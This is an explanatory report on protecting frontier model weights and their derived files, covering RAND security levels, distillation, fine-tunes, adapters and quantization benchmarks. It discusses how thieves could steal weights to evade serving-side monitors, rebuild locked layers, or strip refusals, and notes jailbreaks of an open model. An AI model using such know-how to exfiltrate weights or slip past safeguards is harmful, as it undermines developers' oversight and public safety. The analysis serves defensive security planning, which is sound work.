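# Protecting quantized, distilled and fine-tuned versions of frontier AI models

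## Model weights, derived models and security levels

A frontier AI model is at least as capable as the best models that exist when its developer builds it. Most of today's frontier models are large language models, programs that read text, and often images or sound, and write a reply one word fragment at a time. The program's code is fairly short. Its abilities come from an enormous list of numbers called *weights*, which start out random. Training adjusts them until the model predicts and answers well. When training ends, the developer saves the weights to disk as ordinary computer files, which someone with access can copy.

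Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with their strongest models, keep the weights on servers they control and sell access, so customers send questions and receive only the replies. A stolen copy would be a commercial loss for these companies, and also a danger to the public if the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Guarding one set of weights is already hard, and in practice a developer turns each frontier model into many versions. Some are smaller and cheaper to run, some are more cautious in their answers, and some are fitted to a single customer. The developer has to decide how well to guard each of them.

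### What a thief gains from the weights

Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, gathered public estimates of both costs in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Training was estimated at about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while processing a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model cost less than half a cent. At that rate, the money spent training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens. The figures are old, but the large gap remains, and it makes weights worth stealing. A thief gets the result of all the computing, data and engineering that went into them without paying for any of it.

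According to RAND, a thief also needs the model's architecture and enough computing power to run a stolen model. The architecture is the plan for how the weights fit together. RAND does not count on it staying secret, because it is a small amount of information, many engineers need to know it, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights. That leaves computing power as the only real obstacle. A very large model needs a few servers full of specialised chips, which companies rent out by the hour.

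The developer's safeguards are little help at that point, because most of them are not in the file. When a company serves a model to the public, separate programs screen questions and answers for dangerous content, staff and software watch for patterns of misuse, and the company can close an offender's account. All of this happens on the company's own servers, so a thief who runs the weights on other machines avoids it. The training that makes a model decline harmful requests is in the weights, but Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, accepts that releasing the weights may let others remove trained-in safeguards.

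The developer cannot recall or correct a stolen copy, or see how it is used. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

RAND's second reason for concentrating on weights was that a company can realistically hope to guard them. Know-how is harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that the techniques behind a model are spread over code, documents and people's heads, and that an engineer can give some of them away in a short conversation. By contrast, a company can isolate weights as a single digital object. That description is fair on the day a model's training ends, but it becomes less accurate quite quickly afterwards.

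### One model becomes many files

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters (here, the same as weights) takes months on thousands of chips. Because chips fail, the software regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a snapshot of all the weights from which training can resume. A late checkpoint is nearly the finished model. It is an earlier state of that model rather than something made from it, but it is a full-sized file, and a long training run can leave many of them.

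This main run produces the *parent model*, from which the developer makes all the other versions. The parent model is capable but awkward to offer to the public, because it tends to continue a text in whatever direction the text was already heading, harmful or not. So the developer *fine-tunes* it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests is called *safety tuning*. It produces a second file, also with a trillion weights, many of them slightly different from the parent's.

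A developer may also use the same method to train a *reduced-refusal version*, which refuses fewer requests than the public one, for research, for testing, or for customers it has vetted. A reduced-refusal version that refuses almost nothing is called "helpful-only".

Running the safety-tuned model for millions of people is expensive, so engineers cut the cost by making a *quantized build*, a copy that stores each weight in fewer bits, like rounding 3.14159 to 3.14. The copy still has all trillion weights, but each is slightly less exact and the file is smaller. Customers often use a quantized build rather than the file that came out of training.

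Many customers don't need a model with a trillion parameters. For them, the developer can train a smaller one, perhaps with 50 billion parameters, by *distillation*. A large model, the teacher, answers many questions, and the smaller model, the student, trains on the answers. The student learns its own parameters instead of receiving a rounded or trimmed copy of the teacher's, but it acquires some of the teacher's abilities. Because distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, outsiders can attempt it too, and RAND includes it in its catalogue of attacks.

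An insurance company might ask for a version of the model that drafts claims letters in its own style. The developer fine-tunes the model on several thousand of the company's old letters to produce a *customer fine-tune*, which keeps the original model's general abilities and adds habits, and possibly details, from the customer's data. A leak could therefore harm both the developer and the insurer.

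Saving a new set of a trillion weights for every such customer would be wasteful. Instead, the developer can leave the existing model, called the *base model*, unchanged and train and save only a small set of extra weights, called an *adapter*. The adapter changes the base model's behaviour when a server runs the two together, and does nothing on its own.

A *derived model* is a model or weight file made from a parent model by compression, distillation, fine-tuning or some combination of these. Everything the developer has made from the parent here, apart from the checkpoints, is a derived model. Developers commonly combine these methods. For example, the 50-billion-parameter student will get its own safety tuning and quantized build, and the insurer's adapter may be for the student rather than the large model.

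The files also end up in different places. RAND considers five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, service to the public (including fine-tuning for customers), and installation at another organisation that runs the model itself. The imaginary model could easily be in the first four already, and it would enter the fifth if the insurer insisted on keeping its version in its own building.

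### RAND's five security levels

Before 2024, AI companies had begun to promise security in proportion to a model's dangers, but they had no common way to express how much security that was. To supply one, RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, mostly from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. From this they built five security levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND defines each level by the attacker that a system at that level should withstand, and suggests measures for it in addition to those for all lower levels.

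| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Some of what RAND suggests for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Keep the weights inside the company, control and log access, encrypt as far as possible |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Store weights only on servers, encrypted; block stray copies or search the network for them |
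| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Hold weights in a few centrally managed places; require several people, one of them a key executive, to approve each new full copy |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations, of which they can run more than 100 a year | Isolate the storage and use hardware to limit how fast data can leave it |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Except for copies in production use, keep weights on a network with no connection to the outside |

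RAND describes a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" the attackers that level is meant to stop, but says only that an SL5 system could plausibly claim to stop most operations by its attackers. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve with the means then available and expected that companies would need help from the national security community to reach it.

Once a model has become many files, the most important advice is to keep every copy of the weights on a small number of systems that the company monitors and to which it controls access. RAND recommends this and considers it critical from SL2 upwards because so many other protections depend on it. For example, a company cannot log who opens a copy it has forgotten about. RAND's list of 38 attack vectors has a separate entry for spare copies, such as backups, duplicates that a researcher meant to delete and checkpoints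 left over from training. A thief who finds a less secure copy can take the weights from it, however well the company defends the main one.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights, with some insisting on the low tens and others calling such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The upper levels are therefore best read as informed judgement, and RAND describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

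Others adopted RAND's vocabulary anyway. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) credit RAND with the term SL5 and try to turn that level, RAND's highest, into something a company could build. Their draft comes from a non-profit task force that wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It defines the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft would confine every system that needs direct access to the most sensitive weights, including systems for fine-tuning and for answering queries, to closed-off "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility.

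Company policies in 2026 also still draw on RAND's security levels. Google numbers its levels to match RAND's but adopts only the goals, not the lists of measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry for some of the most dangerous capabilities, and adds that the company cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The shared numbers make such policies easier to compare, but two companies that both cite SL3 may use quite different security measures.

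Present security seems to fall short of these aims. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* story of 4 December in which two unnamed people placed both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic disputed this, saying that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the story. The exact levels are therefore uncertain. The shortfall itself is less so, because Anthropic had conceded in an August risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer had met that standard.

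Protection at the higher levels is therefore scarce, and it is also expensive. RAND expects the money and effort required to rise steeply from one level to the next, and the strictest measures slow down the people who work with the models. Its report mostly treats a model's weights as one thing to guard, and mentions compressed copies, fine-tuning and distillation only in passing. A developer that applied the parent model's security level to every adapter and small distilled model would spend a lot on files that few attackers would want, but relaxing the level too far could leave a model nearly as good as the parent with much weaker protection. Developers therefore have to decide which files derived from a protected model need the same protection as the parent.

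## What makes a derived model sensitive

To decide which derived files need as much protection as the parent model, a developer has to estimate each file's *sensitivity*, meaning how much harm or loss would follow if an outsider obtained it.

### Four reasons to guard a file

A derived model is sensitive most obviously because of what an outsider could do with it. For example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners in June 2026. In its *System Card* (2026), the company treats the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known types of chemical or biological weapon. A derived model that keeps this ability is also dangerous. The developer also has to consider what the derived model could do after cheap further training, because someone who holds the weights can fine-tune them, which may bring out an ability that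 did not appear in tests.

A file can also be sensitive because it helps a thief recreate the parent model. A piece of a large model may be useless by itself and still save a rival much of the cost of training the rest. A small student model helps less, because it can pass on only what it learned from its teacher.

Some files are sensitive because of the data used to train them, such as the insurer's old claims letters. Others reveal training know-how, for example through settings that engineers saved next to the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers to limit how many places hold a complete technique, and a derived file on a customer's premises can undo that work. They leave each organisation to decide which techniques are worth protecting this way.

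The remaining reason a derived model can be sensitive is that it may do things that models anyone can download cannot. The most capable downloadable model at a given date is the *public baseline*. If a public model can already do everything that a stolen file could do, the theft gives the thief little new ability. However good public models become, a stolen file can still expose private data such as the insurer's letters.

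### Six test cases

All six of these files come from the imaginary developer and its trillion-parameter model.

| File | How the developer made it | What a thief would hold |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit serving build | Rounded each of the parent's weights to 4 bits | The whole model, in a smaller file |
| Small distilled model | Trained a 50-billion-parameter student on the parent's answers | A separate model that needs much less hardware |
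| Reduced-refusal version | Fine-tuned the parent to refuse fewer requests | The whole model, with few refusals left |
| Customer fine-tune | Fine-tuned the parent on an insurer's old letters | The whole model, and perhaps details from the letters |
| Adapter alone | Trained a small set of extra weights and stored them apart from the base model | Weights that do nothing until someone runs them with the base model |
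| Misuse classifier | Trained a small model on the parent's outputs to flag dangerous requests | A program that sorts text into "allow" and "block" |

### The argument from inheritance

The argument for guarding all six files like the parent model is that the developer made them from a protected model, so they need the same protection. The full argument has six premises.

1. The parent needs a certain level of protection because of something an outsider could do with it.
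2. The developer made this file from the parent.
3. The dangerous or valuable ability survived in the new file.
4. An outsider who held only this file could use that ability.
5. The outsider could not get the same ability from a model that anyone can download.
6. The file contains nothing else that needs guarding.

If all of these premises are true, the file needs exactly the same level of protection as its parent. Nobody disputes that the parent needs protection or that the file came from it, but each of the other premises is false for some kind of file.

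The argument is strongest for the 4-bit serving build, because it still contains every weight in rounded form and runs without any other file. Rounding may make the model somewhat less capable, and the section on quantized builds covers by how much.

The small distilled model may or may not have kept the dangerous ability, depending on which of the parent model's answers it was trained on. If the questions were all about customer service, it may have learned very little about viruses or hacking. If they were about programming, because the developer wanted a cheap programming assistant, it may have learned a good deal that is useful for breaking into computers. The developer has to test the model to find out, because neither its smaller size nor the parent it came from is enough to tell.

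The misuse classifier also learned from the parent's outputs, but it can only return a label or a score. If the developer trained a small classifier from scratch, a thief could not use it to write attack code. Some developers may instead fine-tune a large language model to act as the classifier, and that file could still contain most of the large model's abilities. Even the small classifier deserves some protection, because a thief could study it privately to learn what the developer's defences miss. This risk comes from the classifier's function and would be just as great if its training data had come from another source.

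An adapter cannot run without its base model, so its sensitivity depends on whether a thief can also get that model. If the base model is public, or the same thief has already taken it, the adapter is ready to use. If the base model is well guarded, the thief can use the adapter mainly for clues about the customer's data and the developer's methods.

The customer fine-tune and the reduced-refusal version both keep the parent model's abilities and run on their own. The parent's level of protection could still be too low for them, because there is more to guard than their abilities. The fine-tune may also contain the insurer's data. The reduced-refusal version saves a thief the work of removing the model's refusals, though how much that adds to the risk depends on how hard the work would have been.

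One argument for inheritance is that no developer can test every file for every dangerous ability, and that tests miss things. This is a fair point about new files, so a developer can start each one at the parent's level and lower it when there is evidence. RAND similarly suggests that companies could apply security measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has yet assessed. The argument is weaker for a file that the developer has already tested thoroughly, including after further training.

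### How the US government marks documents made from secret ones

Governments have long had a similar problem with documents. Under *Executive Order 13526* (2009), US officials mark information confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, secret if the expected damage is serious, and top secret if it is exceptionally grave.

A new document that draws on classified information takes its marking from its sources. This is *derivative classification*, and it applies when someone incorporates, paraphrases or restates the information, or generates it in a new form. The writer carries the markings forward, lists the sources, and keeps the longest period of secrecy among them, without reassessing how damaging the information would be. Plain copying, such as photocopying a secret page, falls outside the definition because it only duplicates the original.

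Under the rule, the marking on derived material depends on the portions it draws from, not simply on the highest marking of any source. ClearanceJobs' *What you need to know about derivative classification* (2020), from a careers site for people with security clearances, gives the example of an employee who condenses four documents into a one-page briefing. Two are secret and a third is top secret, but the employee summarises only a few sentences from the third. Agencies must show which portions of a document are classified and at what level, so the employee can check the marking on those sentences instead of relying on the one on the cover.

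The order also lets officials classify a *compilation* of unclassified items if the collection reveals a damaging connection that the separate items do not. An adapter and a public base model are a rough parallel, since the pair can do something that neither file can do alone.

A single answer from a model about a programming error is harmless, and so are the next hundred, but with enough answers an outsider can train a student model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), reports that the company counts an outsider's distillation attempt as successful if the outsider collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them brings a real improvement on tests of coding, hacking or biology.

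Derived models differ from derived documents in what they retain and how they can be checked. If a report names a spy, a one-line summary that includes the name does just as much damage. A student model, however, may lose one of its teacher's abilities altogether, or keep a version too weak to help an attacker. An official can also read a briefing to see whether it contains the name. Nobody can read a file of 50 billion numbers that way, or mark its sensitive parts as they would mark paragraphs, so the developer has to use tests to infer what the model can do.

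The order also has a rule for doubt that would suit models badly. Officials who have significant doubt about the right level must choose the lower one, and if they doubt that the information needs classifying at all, they must leave it unclassified. According to the order's preamble, democratic principles require that the American people be informed of their government's activities. The public has a much weaker claim to see a company's weights, and the company cannot recall a stolen model. When there is doubt about the right level for an untested derived model, it makes more sense to choose the higher one.

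### Two products with one set of weights

At launch, only vetted partners that defend critical software could use Claude Mythos 5. Its sister product, Claude Fable 5, is open to everyone, but separate programs monitor its traffic for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, for distillation attempts, and for work on building competing frontier models. When one of these programs flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older, weaker model answers instead. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as that older model on hacking tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher.

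Yet both products run on the same weights, as Anthropic states in the card's introduction. It is sensible to treat Fable 5 as the safer product when deciding who may buy each one, but not when deciding how to store the weights. A thief who copied the weights from a server running Fable 5 would leave the monitoring programs behind and have Mythos 5. Under the classification rules, the second copy is a photocopy, so the question of inheritance doesn't arise. Any server that holds the weights for either product therefore needs the protection that Mythos 5 needs.

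Anthropic judged in June that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the unguarded model's biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights, although it did not think such states were making this a priority. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company also expects the incentive for theft to grow as it checks customers more strictly and defends against distillation, because both make it harder to get at the model in other ways. Stronger safeguards on Fable 5 could therefore make the shared weights a more attractive target. Anthropic has since continued the pairing with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

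### A model with layers missing

A large language model processes text in a series of steps called *layers*, each with its own weights. A file that holds most but not all of the layers can't answer questions as it stands, but someone who obtains it might be able to replace the missing ones. The easier they are to replace, the more sensitive the file is.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, studied this because some customers, such as hospitals, need to run and adapt a model in their own buildings. The developer could lock a few layers inside secure hardware and leave the rest open to the customer. To see how well this protects the model, the researchers acted as attackers who held the open layers, could put questions to the running model, and tried to train substitutes for the locked ones. They measured the result with a ratio:

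R(I) = average score of the rebuilt model ÷ average score of the original

Here I is the set of locked layers. A ratio near 1 means the copy works as well as the original, so a defender wants a low ratio. The ratio is lowest, or close to it, when every layer is locked, but then the customer cannot adapt the model. The researchers therefore looked for the smallest set of locked layers that gives almost the same protection.

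The position of the locked layers mattered a great deal. In Llama2-70B, locking the first two layers protected the model about as well as locking all of them. Locking the last two gave much weaker protection, although customers could adapt the model about equally well in both cases. When an older scheme locked only the final layer, the attack recovered nearly all of the model's abilities in the six subject areas tested.

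Huang and colleagues also explain this mathematically, using an idealised model with infinitely many layers in which one layer is replaced by an imperfect substitute. If the replaced layer comes before a certain critical depth, and its new weights come from a random process such as ordinary training, the model's output almost certainly collapses to a matrix of rank one. All the rows of such a matrix are multiples of a single row, so the output holds too little information to be useful. After the critical depth, this collapse is not guaranteed. Roughly speaking, an earlier error can grow more because it passes through more layers.

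A fragment that lacks only the last few layers should therefore get nearly the same protection as the whole model. One that lacks the first few is probably much less sensitive, but the evidence is limited. The models in the experiments had between 1.3 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the attackers trained on at most 500,000 examples. A state could train on far more. An attacker might also find the missing layers in another fragment and complete the model without any training.

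### What anyone can already download

RAND left publicly released models out of its security levels because guarding a copy of a model achieves nothing once anyone can download the model. The public baseline extends this reasoning to different models that are no more capable than a released one. An exemption in EU rules, described in the section on laws and codes, rests on a similar comparison.

The extension needs more care than RAND's original point because copies of one model are equally good at everything, while different models are not. A derived model could be worse than the best public model on average but better at designing a virus, and that ability alone would justify protecting it.

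A theft also differs from a release because if one government steals a model, nobody else can download it, and the remaining copies still need guarding. Similarly, under US rules on documents, a leak does not automatically declassify the information.

The public baseline is now close behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each major open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies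 may have had private models at these levels earlier, so their unreleased weights could be further ahead of open models than these lags.

Open models trail closed ones by more in hacking than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reports results from the research group Epoch AI. The best open model on Epoch AI's combined hacking score was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, which matched the closed models of six to seven months before. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open models, including the earlier GLM-5.2. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.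 Because the lag varies this much by ability, a developer should compare a file with the public baseline separately for each dangerous ability.

A model file can become less sensitive without changing, because open models catch up. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it was ahead of every open model on the index that Raschka used. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed it 148 days later. After that, a thief would have gained less from the same Fable 5 weights for general work. The index tests Fable 5 with its safeguards in place, as customers receive it, so we can't tell from it whether the weights without safeguards had also lost their lead in biology or hacking.

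An earlier model provides more direct evidence on hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help, and restricted it to trusted defenders. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, also had strong abilities of this kind. In the researchers' tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but others also found the model capable. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

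The October measurement still found a lag of six months or more, which suggests that some observers went too far when they concluded, even before GLM-5.3, that restrictions on such models had become pointless. Uren (2026), for example, argued in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had closed the gap. The lag also gave defenders time to find flaws. According to Fasano and colleagues, those with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If someone had stolen the weights in April, attackers could have been looking for the same flaws at the same time.

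US officials must declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standard for classification, and they set a date for this when they classify it. The default is ten years if they cannot settle on an earlier date, and most information can stay classified for up to 25. A model's dangerous abilities can become much less rare within a year, so a developer needs to review its files far more often than every ten years.

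These reviews will not always lower a file's level. An adapter that is useless to outsiders today becomes usable once its base model leaks or the developer publishes that model.

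## Quantized builds used for serving

Of the six test cases, the 4-bit serving build fits the argument from inheritance best, but a developer could reasonably guard it less than the parent if rounding had made it much less capable. How much capability a model loses depends on the number of bits kept, the rounding method, and the task.

### How quantization works

Developers commonly store a new model's weights in BF16, a 16-bit format. A 4-bit format can distinguish only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. To represent the weights more accurately with so few values, engineers divide them into small blocks and give each block its own *scale*, a number that sets how far apart the allowed values are.

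Suppose a block contains the weights 0.42, −0.13, 0.07 and −0.70, and the file can store only whole numbers from −7 to 7. The largest weight, ignoring signs, is 0.70, so a scale of 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10 makes the weights span the available range. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding gives the integers stored in the file. When the model runs, the server multiplies them by the scale.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
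|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 4.2 | 4 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| −0.13 | −1.3 | −1 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.03 |
| −0.70 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.70 | 0 |

For a weight x, with scale s and stored integer q, the steps are:

s = largest weight in the block, ignoring signs ÷ 7

q = round(x ÷ s)

x ≈ s × q

The error is at most half the scale, or 0.05 here. One very large weight makes the whole block less accurate. If the last weight had been −7.00, the scale would have been 1.00 and the other three weights would all have become zero. Engineers keep blocks small so that an outlier reduces the accuracy of only a few other weights.

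The scales take up some space too. *QATFactory* (2026) describes MXFP4, a common 4-bit format in which 32 weights share one 8-bit scale, so each weight takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits. In NVIDIA's NVFP4, 16 weights share a scale, and each weight takes about 4.5 bits. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) gives the same steps as above: find a shared scale, round, and multiply back. The main difference is that both formats replace the whole numbers with 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives, which are closer together near zero.

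Engineers rarely round every weight this far. Many large models are *mixtures of experts*, in which most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each word fragment passes through only a few of them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by researchers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one with 375 billion parameters. The model's experts hold 97% of its parameters, so the researchers rounded only those and left the rest at 16 bits. In the 8-bit build, rounding nearly everything else too saved only 6 of 364 gibibytes (GiB, slightly larger than gigabytes) and lowered the scores.

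### Rounding after training and during it

The simplest way to make a quantized build is to round the weights of a finished model. Better methods run sample text through the model and adjust the rounding to change the output as little as possible. Either way, the developer then has both the 16-bit original and a smaller copy.

The alternative is *quantization-aware training*, in which the model learns to work with rounded weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this method for expert weights. The training software keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight. At every step it rounds the weights to 4 bits, uses the rounded values to calculate the model's output and error, and applies the correction to the 32-bit copy. The weights gradually settle at values that still work well after rounding. Outside training, the model runs directly on the 4-bit weights.

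Some developers now publish only a low-precision version of a model. According to the survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking store their expert weights in 4 bits. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) lists other models released with quantized weights, including MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Their developers have little reason to release a higher-precision version, since training has already adapted the model to the rounding and the low-precision version is faster and cheaper to run.

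If a model's finished product is a 4-bit file, a security rule that gave 4-bit files less protection because they are "compressed copies" would leave the model with no fully protected version outside the training system.

### What survives at 8 and 4 bits

When Meta released its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in 2024, many users doubted that the quantized version was as good as the original. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024) tested this with more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models in three sizes. It reported *recovery*, the quantized model's score as a percentage of the original's.

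The models showed essentially no loss at any size with 8-bit floating-point numbers. At 4 bits, the largest model recovered 99.98% of its original score on an older group of tests and 98.9% on a harder one. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, recovered 98.7% and 96.1%. On a set of programming problems, the largest model's score fell from 86.8% to 85.1%.

Those tests mostly called for short answers, and the models are now old, but newer and much more capable models show a similar pattern. The 375-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* averaged 91.7% over seven tests at 16 bits, 91.8% at 8 and 91.2% at 4. Small models lost more. At 4 bits, the average fell by 6.9 points for a 3.7-billion-parameter model and by 5.3 points for a 0.9-billion-parameter one. The models most worth stealing are therefore likely to lose the least from rounding.

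Even the half-point loss in the large model may come from rounding the *activations*, the intermediate numbers a model calculates as it works, rather than from the weights in the file. The researchers rounded the activations to make the chips run faster. On three of the tests, the average fell by 0.74 points with 4-bit activations, but the loss disappeared when the same 4-bit weights were run with more precise activations. These were single runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but someone who holds the file can use the more precise activations and accept the slower speed.

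One worry about long reasoning is that small errors build up. *ReSET* (2026) gives this as a reason why 4-bit formats remain difficult for models that reason at length before answering. NVIDIA's figures for its own model, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), suggest that careful quantization can largely avoid the problem:

| Test of Nemotron 3.5 Super | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.1% | 71.1% |
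| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 60.7% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 89.5% | 89.9% |
| APEX Shortlist (hard problems needing long reasoning) | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| Tau3 Banking (customer service with software tools) | 18.9% | 17.8% |

The model wrote about 68,000 tokens for each APEX problem, which is long enough for errors to build up. The small gains are probably due to chance. But NVIDIA found a clear loss of about 3 points on a test in which the model must pick out one of several similar items from a very long text.

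None of these tests measures the ability to build a weapon or attack a power grid. The software and science tests are the nearest substitutes, and 4-bit rounding hardly changed scores on them.

### Agents with the same score and more errors

Frontier models increasingly work as agents, which take many steps and use software tools, and results for agents at 4 bits are more mixed. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Dong and colleagues of compressed models on twelve kinds of agent task. Compression to 4 bits made planning and tool use 1% to 3% worse, but reduced accuracy in realistic applications by 10% to 15%. The Nemotron results show no drop that large on realistic software work, so the damage probably varies with the model and the rounding method.

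*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 115 competition programming problems. The models could run their code and revise it. No model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy at 4 bits. This is weak evidence that 4-bit quantization preserves accuracy, because even the best model solved only 14% of the problems, which leaves little room for a drop to show. The smallest model did solve problems differently. Across three runs at 16 bits, it solved 17 problems without testing its code and 10 after testing it. With one 4-bit method, it solved none without testing and 25 after testing.

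A model's final score can also barely change while its errors rise sharply. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran agents through simulated customer-service conversations, 456 for each combination of model, precision and subject. On telephone-company tasks, Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 66.7% at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The score barely moved because the test allowed ten failed calls per conversation and the agent usually recovered. When the researchers counted only conversations with at most two failed calls, the gap between the two versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7.

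Most of the other models showed no such increase. The 4-bit Gemma mostly made the same mistakes as the 16-bit version, but more often. Quantization had little to amplify in models that rarely made those mistakes. At 8 bits, Jang and colleagues found almost no damage in any model.

These extra errors would matter little to a thief whose work can be checked and repeated in private, such as writing a program, but could matter a good deal in a live operation where a few wrong moves raise an alarm. A developer cannot know which use a thief has in mind, so a higher error rate is a poor reason to reduce protection.

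### Where losses become large

A short test can greatly understate how much a model loses when it is quantized below 4 bits. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) compares builds of Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One published 3-bit build scored 96.9% on a mathematics competition, compared with 97.7% for the 16-bit original. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks that take an agent about 150 tool calls each, the same build solved 63% as many tasks as the original.

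Kim then made new builds, choosing the rounding by checking the model on text it had written while working as an agent, rather than on the short pieces of web text that many methods use. Kim also gave more bits to the parts of the model where rounding did the most harm.

| Build of Qwen3.8-27B | Bits per weight | DeepSWE tasks solved | Solved at 16 bits in the same set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsloth | 3.80 | 42.5 | 45.7 |
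| GSQ-RCO | 3.00 | 29 | 45.7 |
| Unsloth | 2.85 | 33 | 45.7 |
| Unsloth | 2.27 | 14.5 | 45.7 |
| Kim | 3.00 | 47 | 44 |
| Kim | 2.50 | 46 | 44 |
| Kim | 2.00 | 33 | 44 |

Unsloth, a publisher of quantized models, ran the tests in the first four rows, using different agent software and averaging several attempts. Comparing each build with the 16-bit result in its own row is therefore safer than comparing it with the other builds. Kim's builds had one attempt at each task, so a score of 47 against 44 does not mean that rounding improved the model.

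With the older methods, losses become large at about 3 bits. With Kim's method, the model performs well at 2.5 bits but worse at 2 bits, including a fall from 97.7% to 86.0% in mathematics. This result comes from a single model, and others may behave differently. Researchers are already trying such low precision on larger models. *GSQ* (2026) describes a 2-bit build of Kimi-K2.5 in which only the experts are quantized.

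A developer's security policy therefore should not treat every file quantized below a fixed number of bits as harmless. New rounding methods can move that threshold within months. Further training may also repair a damaged build, and Kim expects it to recover some of what the 2-bit version lost.

### File size and limits on outgoing data

A model file's size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by 8. A model with 1 trillion parameters takes 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits, 1 TB at 8 bits, and about 0.53 TB in MXFP4, including its scales.

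The size of a quantized build matters for a defence that relies on model weights being large. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes limits on how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, which are meant to make copying "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect.

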